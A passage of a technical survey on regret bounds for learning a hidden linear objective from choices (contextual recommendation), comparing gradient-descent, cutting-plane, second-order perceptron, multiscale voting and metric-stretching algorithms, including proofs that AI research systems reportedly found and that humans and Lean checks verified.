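The factor 2 is the greatest possible distance between two options in the unit ball. A strategy whose total loss in the game is at most $M$ therefore gives a recommender with regret at most $2M$.

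In the driver's first round, the learner's estimate was (1, 0) and the reply was B − A = (−0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. The driver lost 0.28, but the loss in the game was 0.28 + 0.6 = 0.88, because it also includes the margin of 0.6 by which the learner favoured the wrong route.

Cai and colleagues point out that this argument only needs the driver's route to be at least as good as the recommended one, although the regret then measures the shortfall from the driver's route. The argument doesn't bound regret against the best route, because a driver who accepts every recommendation gives the learner no information. Gollapudi and colleagues handle such a driver by showing a list of $L$ routes out of $A$ and assuming that the driver picks a route at least as good as the best one listed. This multiplies their regret bounds by $A/(L-1)$.

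### Distance: gradient descent

The simplest strategy moves the estimate a fixed distance α in the direction of each reply, so that $p_{t+1}=p_t+\alpha v_t$. Expanding the square gives

$$\|p_{t+1}-w^*\|^2=\|p_t-w^*\|^2-2\alpha r_t+\alpha^2 .$$

Each reply reduces the squared distance between the estimate and $w^*$ by an amount proportional to the loss, but overshooting can add back up to $\alpha^2$. If the learner starts at zero, this squared distance is initially at most 1, and it is never negative. Summing over $T$ rounds therefore gives $2\alpha\sum r_t\le 1+\alpha^2T$. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt T$, the total loss in the game is at most $\sqrt T$, and the regret is at most $2\sqrt T$.

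*An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach in a slightly different form, which adds a multiple of $\delta_t$ instead of $v_t$ and moves the estimate back if it leaves the set of allowed objectives. For weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1, the paper also gives a method that multiplies the weights up or down, with regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln d}$ if the options differ by at most a constant on each attribute.

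The proof adds a term of $\alpha^2$ at every step, even for a direction that has already come up a thousand times, and these terms make the bound depend on the horizon $T$. In general online linear optimization, an adversary may choose any linear losses, and no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. But *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) notes that an optimal choice carries more information than an arbitrary linear loss, because it depends on the same $w^*$ that defines the regret.

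### Volume: cutting through the centre

Each reply also rules out every objective on the wrong side of $p_t$. Let $K_t$ be the region that remains. If the learner names the centroid of $K_t$, Grünbaum's theorem guarantees that the cut removes at least $1/e$ (about 37 percent) of the volume, so the volume shrinks exponentially.

A region with small volume can still allow large losses, because it can be thin but long. Standard cutting-plane methods are designed to produce one cut close to $w^*$, and Gollapudi and colleagues observe that these methods don't ensure later cuts are close too. The researchers therefore pad $K_t$ with a ball of radius $1/T$ and choose the centroid of the padded region. Every round with a loss of at least $1/T$ then shrinks the padded volume by a constant factor. That volume starts at no more than $(1+1/T)^d$ times the volume of the unit ball and never falls below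 $(1/T)^d$ times it, so it can shrink by a factor of at most $(T+1)^d$. There can therefore be only $O(d\log T)$ rounds with a loss of at least $1/T$, and each loses at most about 2. The other rounds together lose at most $T\cdot 1/T=1$.

The logarithm comes from the padding. In contextual search, the learner sees the direction before it guesses, so it can choose how much to pad $K_t$ based on the region's width in that direction. In the cutting-plane game, it learns the direction only after it guesses, so it has to use the same padding in every round, and that padding must be small enough that $T$ losses of that size add little to the total.

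Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, independently found an algorithm with a similar cutoff. It surrounds the possible objectives with an ellipsoidal cone and uses the cone's central direction as its estimate. In each round it either shrinks the cone or loses at most $d/T$, so the rounds that don't shrink the cone add at most $d$ to the total loss. The total loss is at most of order $d^4\ln T$.

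Gollapudi and colleagues also proved a regret bound of $\exp(O(d\log d))$, which does not depend on $T$ but grows much faster with $d$. Their algorithm uses no padding and picks the centre of the *John ellipsoid*, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside $K_t$. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, the bound would be $d^d$, or ten billion for ten attributes. Ignoring other constants too, it would then be smaller than $d\ln T$ only if $\ln T$ exceeded a billion.

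Menus of two already had a polynomial, horizon-free bound in 2021. The difference between the two options determines the direction of the reply, up to its sign, before the learner picks. The same paper uses this in a randomised strategy. As the padding varies, the centroid of the padded region traces a curve whose length is polynomial in $d$. The learner places $O(d^4)$ points along the curve and picks one at random, which has a chance of order $1/d^4$ of being close to the centroid it would have chosen had it known the direction. Sakaue and colleagues calculate the resulting regret as $O(d^5\log^2d)$ when every menu is a line segment that the learner sees in advance. A menu of two is equivalent, since a linear objective is always highest at an end of the segment. The bound is still large, since $d^5$ is ten billion for 100 attributes.

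All these methods must also store up to $T$ cuts. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that finding the padded centroid takes about $d^5T^3$ operations per round. With 100 attributes and 1,000 rounds, that is about $10^{19}$ operations per round.

### Log-determinant: remembering directions in a matrix

A matrix can summarise the cuts in $d^2$ numbers. Sakaue and colleagues use the *online Newton step*, a standard method from online optimization. After each round, it adds a constant multiple of $\delta_t\delta_t^\top$ to a matrix $A$ and steps along $A^{-1}\delta_t$ instead of $\delta_t$. The steps become shorter in directions that have come up often. If a step leaves the unit ball, the learner returns to the nearest point of the ball, with distances measured by $A$. This projection takes about $d^3$ operations. The regret is $O(d\ln T)$.

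Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, then removed the projection. Multiplying the learner's estimate by a positive number doesn't change its recommendations, so the estimate doesn't have to stay in the ball. Removing the projection greatly reduces computation for a reward head with 4,096 features, where $d^2$ is 17 million and $d^3$ is 69 billion.

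The method is a version of the *second-order perceptron*, an older algorithm for classification. Let $S_t=\delta_1+\dots+\delta_t$ and $A_t=\lambda I+\sum_{i\le t}\delta_i\delta_i^\top$ for a constant $\lambda>0$. The next estimate is $A_t^{-1}S_t$. Since the regret is $\langle w^*,S_T\rangle$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$R_T^2\;\le\;\big(w^{*\top}A_Tw^*\big)\,\big(S_T^\top A_T^{-1}S_T\big).$$

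The first factor is at most $\lambda$ plus the sum of the squared losses. On the unit ball a loss is at most 2, so its square is at most twice the loss, and the factor is at most $\lambda+2R_T$. The second factor starts at zero and rises by at most $\delta_t^\top A_t^{-1}\delta_t$ per round, because the learner's estimate ranked its own pick at least as high as the chooser's. These increases add up to at most $L_T=\ln\det(A_T/\lambda)$. Solving $R_T^2\le(\lambda+2R_T)L_T$ yields

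$$R_T\le 2L_T+\sqrt{\lambda L_T}.$$

The logarithm comes from the determinant, which is the product of $d$ eigenvalues. Each round can raise the sum of the eigenvalues of $A_T$ by up to 4, so $L_T$ can reach $d\ln(1+4T/(\lambda d))$, which keeps growing with $T$.

In classification, mistake bounds for the second-order perceptron contain terms that can be arbitrarily large if some examples lie close to the decision boundary. Sakaue's bound has no such terms, because mistakes on near-ties add little regret.

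Sakaue and colleagues called $O(d\ln T)$ tight up to the logarithm because their lower bound is of order $d$. But the menus used to prove that bound contain options of length about $\sqrt d$. On the unit ball, their lower bound is of order $\sqrt d$, so the gap there was a factor of $\sqrt d\ln T$.

In early 2026, Oki and Sakaue's *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* still listed a horizon-free bound polynomial in $d$ as an open problem for general menus. It solved the problem for menus with a particular exchange structure, such as all ways of choosing three items out of ten. If the chooser takes item $i$ when it could have swapped $i$ for $j$, then $i$ has the higher weight. A learner that respects every ordering it has seen can make a wrong recommendation only if the chooser's answer reveals a new ordering, and there are at most $d(d-1)/2$ orderings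 to learn. This gives an $O(d^2)$ bound when the loss per round is at most a constant, and a volume argument improves it to $O(d\log d)$. Kitaoka's *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) obtained finite regret from the online Newton step when the options have bounded integer scores. Dewasurendra's vote later achieved regret of order $d$ for arbitrary menus, but it requires $T^{\Theta(d)}$ computation per round.

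### A metric with a limited budget

Cai and colleagues reached order $d$ with about $d^2$ operations per round, plus one search of the menu for the best option. Their learner keeps an estimate $p_t$, starting at zero, and a *metric* $H_t$, a positive definite matrix that starts as the identity. After a reply $v_t$, it computes

$$s_t=\sqrt{v_t^\top H_t^{-1}v_t},\qquad H_{t+1}=H_t+\frac{\tau}{s_t}\,v_tv_t^\top,\qquad p_{t+1}=p_t+\alpha H_{t+1}^{-1}v_t .$$

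The number $s_t$ is 1 for a direction unrelated to any earlier reply and falls as similar directions recur. The constants α and τ depend only on $d$ and on $R$, the largest possible length of $w^*$. The learner doesn't need the horizon as an input.

This update differs from the earlier ones because it divides by $s_t$. With a single attribute, $H$ is a number $h$ and $s^2=1/h$. If the learner added τ to $h$ in every round, $h$ would grow like $\tau t$ and the sum of the $s_t^2$ would grow like $\ln T$. Dividing by $s$ means adding $\tau\sqrt h$ instead, so $h$ grows like $t^2$ and the sum of the $s_t^2$ converges, like the sum of $1/t^2$.

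**Contraction.** The proof follows the distance from the estimate to $w^*$ as measured by the current metric, $D_t^2=(p_t-w^*)^\top H_t(p_t-w^*)$. In one round it changes by

$$D_{t+1}^2-D_t^2=-2\alpha r_t+\frac{\tau r_t^2}{s_t}+\alpha^2\,v_t^\top H_{t+1}^{-1}v_t .$$

The second term on the right appears because stretching the metric makes the remaining distance count for more. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $r_t\le D_ts_t$, so this term is at most $\tau D_tr_t$. As long as $\tau D_t\le\alpha$, it uses up at most half of the gain of $2\alpha r_t$. The last term is at most $\alpha^2s_t^2$, because $H_{t+1}$ is at least as large as $H_t$ in every direction. Therefore

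$$D_{t+1}^2\le D_t^2-\alpha r_t+\alpha^2s_t^2 .$$

This learner's penalty in each round is $\alpha^2s_t^2$, compared with $\alpha^2$ for gradient descent. The same calculation shows why the learner divides by $s_t$ and not by a higher power. Dividing by $s_t^2$ would stretch the metric faster, but the penalty could exceed the gain when $s_t$ is small.

**The trace potential.** To limit the sum of the $s_t^2$, the proof uses $\operatorname{tr}(H_t^{-1/2})$, the sum of $1/\sqrt h$ over the eigenvalues $h$ of $H_t$. It starts at $d$ and can never be negative. The Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of an updated matrix gives

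$$H_t^{-1}-H_{t+1}^{-1}=\frac{\tau}{s_t+\tau s_t^2}\,H_t^{-1}v_tv_t^\top H_t^{-1}.$$

The square root is concave, so its trace changes by at least as much as the tangent at $H_t^{-1}$ predicts. Applying this to the formula above shows that the potential falls by at least

$$\frac{\tau}{2s_t(1+\tau s_t)}\,v_t^\top H_t^{-3/2}v_t .$$

Jensen's inequality for the convex function $x^{3/2}$ gives $v_t^\top H_t^{-3/2}v_t \ge s_t^3$. Both $s_t$ and $\tau$ are at most 1, so $1+\tau s_t$ is at most 2, and the potential falls by at least $\tau s_t^2/4$ in every round. The potential can fall by at most $d$ in total, so $\sum s_t^2\le 4d/\tau$ for any number of rounds. The log-determinant also bounds this kind of sum, but it starts at zero and can grow without limit.

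**The constants.** Cai and colleagues set $\alpha=R/(2\sqrt3\,d)$ and $\tau=1/(6d)$. Then $\sum s_t^2\le 24d^2$, and all the step costs together come to at most

$$\alpha^2\cdot 24d^2=\frac{R^2}{12d^2}\cdot 24d^2=2R^2 .$$

Since $D_1^2\le R^2$, the squared distance never exceeds $3R^2$. This in turn gives $\tau D_t\le\sqrt3R/(6d)=\alpha$, the condition that the contraction needs in the next round, so the induction goes through. Adding up the contraction inequality gives $\alpha\sum r_t\le 3R^2$, and therefore

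$$\sum_t r_t\;\le\;\frac{3R^2}{\alpha}\;=\;6\sqrt3\,dR\;\approx\;10.4\,dR .$$

On the unit ball, $R=1$, so with the factor of 2 from the reduction, the regret is at most $12\sqrt3\,d$, or about $20.8d$. Versions of the algorithm also tolerate a limited amount of wrong feedback and perform better when the replies span few dimensions.

### Who found the proof

Cai and colleagues credit the main result entirely to Cogentic, an AI system for mathematical discovery that several of them built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. According to their note on the paper, the only human input was an initial prompt asking for a full proof. Three of them proposed the problem, which two of the three, Guruganesh and Paes Leme, had left open in their 2021 paper with Gollapudi. They say that they verified the proofs, placed the result in the literature and extended its applications, and that they wrote the paper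 with help from other AI models. Readers can check the argument by hand, since it consists of two short lemmas and textbook matrix inequalities.

### Two rounds by hand

With two attributes and $R=1$, the constants are $\alpha=1/(4\sqrt3)\approx0.144$ and $\tau=1/12\approx0.083$. The driver and menus are the same as before. The learner's estimate starts at zero, which ranks all routes equally, so in round 1 it breaks the tie with the vector (1, 0) and recommends A.

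| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate $p_t$ | (0, 0) | (−0.080, 0.107) |
| Learner recommends, driver takes | A, B | D, C |
| Reply $v_t$ | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.832, −0.555) |
| Value lost by the driver | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Loss in the game, $r_t$ | 0.28 | 0.181 |
| $s_t$ | 1 | 0.965 |
| New metric $H_{t+1}$, by rows | (1.030, −0.040), (−0.040, 1.053) | (1.090, −0.080), (−0.080, 1.080) |
| New estimate $p_{t+1}$ | (−0.080, 0.107) | (0.025, 0.040) |
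| $D^2$, before and after | 1, 0.945 | 0.945, 0.913 |
| Upper limit on the new $D^2$ from the contraction | 0.980 | 0.938 |
| $\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1/2})$, before and after | 2, 1.961 | 1.961, 1.924 |

In round 1, $v_1$ is an eigenvector of the new metric with eigenvalue 13/12, so the step is $\alpha\cdot\frac{12}{13}v_1$. In round 2, $s_2$ is slightly below 1 because the new direction is almost opposite to the first, and the metric does not distinguish between opposite directions.

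The new estimate is very short, but only its direction affects the recommendations. It points within five degrees of the driver's true weights, while the simpler learner was 31 degrees off after the same two rounds. Most of the improvement comes from starting at zero and scaling both replies to length 1. With τ this small, the metric has had little effect so far. In round 3, the learner correctly recommends E.

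### When the horizon-free bound is the smaller one

A bound that doesn't grow with $T$ is eventually smaller than one that does, but how soon depends on its constant. The explicit guarantees below are for 100 attributes on the unit ball, with $\lambda=4d$ for the second-order perceptron, as Sakaue suggests for this scale.

| Rounds | Gradient descent, $2\sqrt T$ | Second-order perceptron | Cai and colleagues |
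|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 305 | 2,078 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 1,353 | 2,078 |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 2,449 | 2,078 |
| 10 billion | 200,000 | 3,506 | 2,078 |

Cai and colleagues' bound becomes the smallest only after about 20 million rounds. The bounds in the table are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show which algorithm would lose least on ordinary menus.

The factor $d$ in the new bound comes from the small steps. A stretch of the metric is permanent, so τ has to be of order $1/d$ to keep the distance under control, and α has to shrink with it. In the cutting-plane game, the total loss can in fact be of order $d$. Cai and colleagues consider the case $w^*=e_1$ with an adversary that always replies $e_1$. The estimate moves by at most α per round, so with 100 attributes it needs at least 173 rounds to get halfway, and the learner loses at least 1/2 in each of them. On a menu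 of $e_1$ and $-e_1$, one wrong pick would make the estimate a small positive multiple of $e_1$, which already ranks the two options correctly. The example shows that the analysis of the game is tight up to a constant, but it leaves open how much the recommender can lose. Gupta and colleagues later reduced the bound to order $\sqrt d$ for both the game and menus by letting the learner undo old stretches.

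## Error-free choices: algorithms that reach the square root of d

With 100 attributes, an adversary can force a loss of about 10, but Cai and colleagues guarantee only that the loss is at most 2,078. Much of that gap comes from a factor of √d between the lower and upper bounds. Sakaue removed this factor in September 2026 with an algorithm that is far too slow to run, and Gupta and colleagues removed it in October with one that runs in polynomial time. Sakaue's proof adds up the loss scale by scale, an idea he took from Dewasurendra's voting algorithm, published in August.

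### A vote at every scale

Dewasurendra's learner keeps a large collection of candidate objectives and turns each one into a test that approves or rejects options. On the unit-ball scale, the tests at scale $j$ have tolerance $2^{-j}$ (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). A test approves an option if, under its candidate objective, the option falls short of the best one on the menu by no more than the tolerance. The candidates lie so close together that, whatever $w^*$ is, at least one of them gives the shortfall of every option to within the tolerance. This candidate is the *witness* for that scale, and the learner doesn't know which one it is.

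The tests at scale $j$ start with equal shares of a total weight of $2^{-j}$, so all the weights together add up to 1. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner recommends the option whose approving tests have the most weight, counting all scales together.
2. It deletes every test that rejects the option the chooser took.
3. It doubles the weight of every test that approves the chooser's option and rejects the recommended one.

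The total weight never rises. Doubling adds the weight of the tests that approve only the chooser's option, and deletion removes at least the weight of the tests that approve only the recommended option. Because the recommended option won the vote, deletion removes at least as much weight as doubling adds.

The learner never deletes the witness at scale $j$, because an error-free chooser's option has no shortfall under $w^*$ and therefore a shortfall of at most $2^{-j}$ under the witness. If the recommended option's shortfall under the witness is also at most $2^{-j}$, the true loss is at most $2^{1-j}$. Every larger loss therefore doubles the witness's weight. That weight starts at $2^{-j}/N_j$, where $N_j$ is the number of candidates at scale $j$, and can't exceed 1, so it doubles at most $\log_2N_j+j$ times. The bound at scale 1 limits the number of rounds with a loss above 1, the bound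 at scale 2 limits the number with a loss above 1/2, and so on.

To bound the total loss, multiply each of these counts by its threshold and add them up. A loss of 0.7, for example, exceeds the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the sum covers it in full. This gives

$$R_T\le\sum_{j\ge1}2^{1-j}\big(\log_2N_j+j\big).$$

At scale $j$, $(6\cdot2^j)^d$ candidates are enough. The logarithm of this number grows linearly with $j$, while the factor $2^{1-j}$ that multiplies it halves at each scale, so the sum converges to about $9.2d$. With 100 attributes, the logarithmic terms contribute 359 at scale 1, 229 at scale 2, 140 at scale 3 and 917 in total. Smaller terms raise the guarantee to 923.

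With a single tolerance ε, the same argument bounds the loss by $\log_2N+2T\varepsilon$, and even the best ε for a known horizon leaves a term of order $d\log T$. Dewasurendra ran a stress test with two attributes and 512 rounds, on a scale where no round can lose more than 1. In each round, an adversary chose from a fixed set of menus the one on which the learner would lose most. The multiscale vote lost 2.07 on average, while learners with a single tolerance of 1/4 or 1/32 lost 88.9 and 21.3. Picking the best single tolerance for each objective in hindsight gave an average loss of 2.00, so the multiscale vote did almost as well without a tolerance chosen in advance.

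That vote used 6,427 tests. In general, the number of tests grows like $T^{\Theta(d)}$. With 100 attributes, the bound on the number of candidates at scale 1 alone is $12^{100}$, or about $10^{108}$.

### Polynomials in place of candidates

The coarsest scale contributes the most to Dewasurendra's sum because catching losses above 1 takes so many candidates. Sakaue replaces the candidates at each scale with a space of polynomials, whose dimension is much smaller at the coarse scales.

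At scale $k=0,1,2,\dots$, he uses polynomials in $d$ variables of degree at most $m_k=2\cdot4^k+2$. Such a polynomial has $D_k=\binom{d+m_k}{d}$ coefficients. Each pair of options $x,y$ becomes a symmetric matrix $B_k(x,y)$ with $D_k$ rows, and $w^*$ becomes a unit vector $\phi_k$ with $D_k$ entries. The learner can compute the matrices from the options alone, and $\phi_k$ appears only in the proof. The number $\phi_k^\top B_k(x,y)\phi_k$ is positive if $y$ is worth more than $x$, negative if it is worth less, and zero if they tie. Up to a factor between 1/2 and 2, it equals

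$$\frac{\|y-x\|}{\sqrt2}\,z^3e^{-z^2},\qquad z=2^k\,\frac{\langle w^*,y-x\rangle}{\|y-x\|}.$$

The function $z^3e^{-z^2}$ peaks at about $z=1.2$ and is close to zero when $z$ is very small or very large. Scale $k$ therefore responds mostly to pairs whose difference in value, divided by their distance, is about $2^{-k}$. Adding the numbers from all scales, each weighted by $2^{-k}$, gives the difference in value up to a constant factor.

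The learner keeps a score matrix $W_k$ for each scale, starting at zero, and normalises its exponential to get $\rho_k=e^{W_k}/\operatorname{tr}e^{W_k}$. This matrix plays the role of a probability distribution over the possible $\phi_k$. A round on a finite menu goes as follows:

1. For every pair of options, the learner computes $C_{ij}=\sum_k2^{-k}\operatorname{tr}(\rho_kB_k(x_i,x_j))$, which measures how strongly the scores favour $x_j$ over $x_i$.
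2. It finds probabilities $p_i$ such that $\sum_ip_iC_{ij}\le0$ for every $j$, and draws its recommendation from them. No option is then favoured over the learner's pick on average.
3. When the chooser takes $y$, it adds $\sum_ip_i\big(\eta B_k(x_i,y)-\eta^2B_k(x_i,y)^2\big)$ to each $W_k$, with $\eta=1/512$.

The learner randomises because the scores may favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and then no single option satisfies the condition in step 2. The minimax theorem guarantees that suitable probabilities always exist. A menu of two options cannot produce such a cycle, so the learner can recommend the favoured option.

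The proof follows the quantity $\ln\operatorname{tr}e^{W_k}-\phi_k^\top W_k\phi_k$, which starts at $\ln D_k$ and is never negative. Step 2 ensures that the weighted sum of the first terms doesn't rise, and each update increases the weighted sum of the second terms by at least a fixed fraction of the loss, apart from small errors with a bounded total. The total loss is therefore at most a constant times $\sum_k2^{-k}\ln D_k$, plus another constant. With 100 attributes, the first terms of this sum are:

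| Scale $k$ | $2^k$ | Degree $m_k$ | $\ln D_k$ | $2^{-k}\ln D_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 31.5 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 34 | 73.4 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 130 | 154.5 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 514 | 269.7 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 2,050 | 401.2 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 8,194 | 538.0 | 8.4 |

The largest contribution comes from $2^k=8$, close to $\sqrt{100}=10$. When $2^k$ is well below $\sqrt d$, $\ln D_k$ is roughly the degree times a logarithm, so the last column grows roughly like $2^k$. When $2^k$ is well above $\sqrt d$, $\ln D_k$ is roughly $d$ times a logarithm, so the last column shrinks roughly like $d/2^k$. Near $2^k=\sqrt d$, where the two ranges meet, the contribution is of order $\sqrt d$. The whole sum is about 119 for 100 attributes, and Sakaue proves that it is at most $36\sqrt d$ in any dimension.

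The multiplier in front of this sum is large because, with $\eta=1/512$, Sakaue's estimates show only that an update captures a fraction $2^{-15}$ of the loss. The resulting bound is about 1.2 million times $\sqrt d$, which he rounds up to $2^{21}\sqrt d$ in his theorem on expected regret. He did not try to optimise the constant. The theorem is important because it settled the order of growth, but as stated it improves on Cai and colleagues' $20.8d$ only for objectives with more than ten billion attributes.

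The algorithm is also impractical to run. It uses scales 0 to 2 in the first round and adds finer ones later. With 100 attributes, the score matrix at scale 2 already has about $7\times10^{31}$ rows. Sakaue proves that a version with rational arithmetic finishes every round, but he gives no polynomial bound on its running time. He left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret of order √d.

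### Why permanent stretches cost a factor of √d

Gupta and colleagues answered that question by returning to the cutting-plane game, with its guesses $p_t$, replies $v_t$ and losses $r_t$. They started from the algorithm of Cai and colleagues, which never undoes the stretching of its metric.

That algorithm's total loss is of order $1/\alpha$, where α is the step size, so larger steps would give a better bound. But because its stretches are permanent, their scale τ can't be much larger than α. The trace potential limits the sum of the $s_t^2$ only to $4d/\tau$, so the bound on the total cost of the steps is

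$$\alpha^2\cdot\frac{4d}{\tau}\approx4d\alpha .$$

This stays bounded only if $\alpha$ is of order $1/d$, which makes the loss of order $d$. If the stretches were much heavier, with weight $1/(8s_t^2)$ instead of $\tau/s_t$, the sum of the $s_t^2$ would be of order $d$. The steps would then contribute about $\alpha^2d$ in total, so $\alpha$ could be of order $1/\sqrt d$ and the loss of order $\sqrt d$.

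Heavy stretches can stop the learner's progress if they are permanent. An example is the earlier adversary that always replies $e_1$ when $w^*=e_1$, with $d=100$. Gupta and colleagues use $\alpha=1/(3\sqrt d)$, which is 1/30 here. Each stretch multiplies the metric along $e_1$ by 9/8, so each step is 8/9 as long as the one before. Together the steps cover at most $9\alpha=0.3$, so the learner loses at least 0.7 in every round.

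### Undoing a stretch

Gupta and colleagues' learner makes heavy stretches but removes each one after the estimate has moved far enough from the point where the learner made it. Every stretch $i$ has a *slab*, the region between two parallel planes at distance $4\alpha s_i^2$ on either side of $p_{i+1}$, measured along $v_i$. The stretch stays active only while the estimate is inside this slab. The slab doesn't restrict where $w^*$ lies.

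The learner starts at $p_1=0$ with no stretches. A round goes like this:

1. The learner names $p_t$ and receives $v_t$.
2. It moves the estimate continuously for a time α with velocity $H^{-1}v_t$. Here $H$ is the identity matrix plus $\gamma_iv_iv_i^\top$ for every active stretch $i$. The moment the estimate reaches the edge of an active slab, the learner removes that stretch from $H$, and the path changes direction.
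3. At the end of the move, it computes $s_t^2=v_t^\top H^{-1}v_t$ and adds a stretch of weight $\gamma_t=1/(8s_t^2)$ along $v_t$. The new slab is centred on the new estimate $p_{t+1}$.

The path consists of straight segments, so the learner can calculate exactly when it will reach each edge. The learner uses no random numbers and doesn't need to know the horizon.

In the example with $w^*=e_1$, the learner makes its first stretch at 0.033 on the way from 0 to 1. The far edge of its slab is at 0.167, and the estimate gets there in round 7. Eventually the learner removes old stretches about as fast as it adds new ones, and the estimate advances by about 0.017 a round. The estimate is halfway to $w^*$ after about 28 rounds, compared with at least 173 rounds with the small permanent stretches of Cai and colleagues.

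**The refund.** The proof again follows the squared distance between the estimate and $w^*$ in the current metric. Three kinds of event change it:

- Moving the estimate in round $t$ changes it by at most $-2\alpha r_t+\alpha^2s_t^2$.
- Adding stretch $t$ increases it by a penalty of $\gamma_ta^2$, where $a=\langle w^*-p_{t+1},v_t\rangle$ is the distance still to go along $v_t$.
- Removing the stretch later reduces it by a refund of $\gamma_t(a-\Delta)^2$, where Δ is how far the estimate has moved along $v_t$ in the meantime.

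The penalty minus the refund is $\gamma_t(2a\Delta-\Delta^2)$. The quadratic term $a^2$, which forced Cai and colleagues to keep their stretches small, has cancelled. The remainder is linear in $a$, and the width of the slab limits its size.

Let $\xi_t$ be the distance that the move in round $t$ carried the estimate along $v_t$. It lies between 0 and $\alpha s_t^2$, and $a=r_t-\xi_t$. The move, the penalty and the refund together change the squared distance by at most

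$$-2\alpha r_t+\alpha^2s_t^2+2\gamma_t\Delta\,r_t-\gamma_t\Delta(\Delta+2\xi_t).$$

When the estimate reaches the edge of the slab, $|\Delta|=4\alpha s_t^2$, so $\gamma_t|\Delta|=\alpha/2$. The third term is then at most $\alpha r_t$, which is half the gain in the first term. The amount subtracted at the end is at least $\frac{\alpha}{2}(4\alpha s_t^2-2\alpha s_t^2)=\alpha^2s_t^2$, which offsets what the step adds. In total, a stretch that the learner later removes contributes at most $-\alpha r_t$.

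The learner has to stop exactly at the edge because removing the stretch earlier could leave Δ too small for the refund to cover the step, and removing it later could let the third term exceed $\alpha r_t$. A learner that took a whole step with a fixed metric and checked the slabs afterwards could overshoot a narrow slab by many times its width.

**Stretches that remain.** For a stretch that is still active at the end of the game, the contribution is at most $-\alpha r_t+\frac98\alpha^2s_t^2$. To bound the extra terms, the proof builds a second metric $\bar H$ from these stretches only. The trace of $\bar H^{-1}$ starts at $d$, stays positive and falls by at least $s_t^2/9$ with each stretch, so the $s_t^2$ of the remaining stretches add up to at most $9d$. Since the squared distance starts at no more than 1, and $\alpha^2d=1/9$,

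$$\alpha\sum_tr_t\;\le\;1+\frac98\,\alpha^2\cdot9d\;=\;\frac{17}{8}.$$

Dividing by α gives a loss of at most $\frac{51}{8}\sqrt d$ in the game. Converting the game into recommendations doubles this bound, so the resulting recommender, which is proper, has regret of at most $12.75\sqrt d$ on menus.

**Running time.** The learner must store every active stretch, and there can be $t-1$ by round $t$. Over $T$ rounds, it needs $O(d^2+Td)$ operations per round on average, plus one search of the menu for the best option. A single round can take $O(td^2+t^2d)$ operations, because the path may turn many times. Gupta and colleagues also give a faster variant that doesn't add a stretch when $s_t^2$ is at most $(t+1)^{-4}$. This variant needs $O(d^2\log T)$ operations per round on average, and its regret is still below $12.82\sqrt d$. With 100 attributes, the variant has at most about 53,000 active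 stretches after a million rounds.

These counts assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. Rounding would break the original proof, because the refund exactly offsets the loss from a step. A version with lighter stretches and wider slabs tolerates rounding errors and guarantees regret of at most $42\sqrt d$.

### The guarantees in numbers

On the unit ball, each recommendation loses at most 2, so a horizon-free bound is informative only once the number of rounds $T$ exceeds half the bound. Gradient descent's regret is at most $2\sqrt T$ in any dimension, and a horizon-free bound improves on this only once $T$ exceeds a quarter of the bound's square. The last two columns of the table are for 100 attributes.

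| | Bound for $d=100$ | Bound for $d=4{,}096$ | Rounds until it beats 2 a round | Rounds until it beats $2\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any learner, $\sqrt d$ | 10 | 64 | – | – |
| Gupta and colleagues | 128 | 816 | 64 | 4,065 |
| Dewasurendra | 923 | 37,566 | 462 | 213,000 |
| Cai and colleagues | 2,078 | 85,134 | 1,040 | 1.08 million |
| Sakaue | 21 million | 134 million | 10.5 million | $1.1\times10^{14}$ |

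Gupta and colleagues' bound is the smallest of the four upper bounds in every dimension, and its advantage grows with $d$. For a reward head with 4,096 features, it is about a hundredth of the bound for permanent stretches. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is smaller than the table shows, because the algorithm never randomises, which raises its lower bound to $2\sqrt d$. With 100 attributes, its worst-case regret is between 20 and 128.

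### How well checked the proofs are

All four upper bounds come from preprints dated August 2026 or later. None of the three new constructions is listed as accepted by a journal or conference. Independent checking matters because AI systems did much of the mathematical work. Sakaue says he obtained his main result through extended discussions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gupta and colleagues credit the first complete proof of their main result to Colosseum, a fully automated research system built on Google's Gemini 4, and say they verified the proof and edited it for clarity.

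Both papers report checks in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Sakaue's check, done with AI assistance, covers the existence of a learner with regret of at most $2^{21}\sqrt d$ and of its version in rational arithmetic. It assumes some standard theorems. Gupta and colleagues report verifying all their results in Lean. Such a check shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a reader still has to confirm that the statement matches the theorem in the paper. Dewasurendra reports no Lean check, but his argument for error-free choices is short enough to verify by hand.

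Gupta and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can achieve regret of order √d with computation per round that is polynomial in $d$ and independent of $T$. Making the stretches permanent keeps computation within that limit, but guarantees only regret of order $d$. A learner that may later undo its stretches has to store them, so even the faster variant needs computation per round that grows with $\log T$.

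## Choices that are wrong at a fixed rate or in limited total

Suppose every patient needs the same dose of a drug, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a doctor searches for it by bisection. The right dose is 0.3, so the first guess of 0.5 is too high. If the doctor misreads the patient's reaction and concludes that the dose was too low, bisection discards every dose below 0.5. From then on each guess is more than 0.2 too high, even if the doctor reads every later patient correctly, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of patients.

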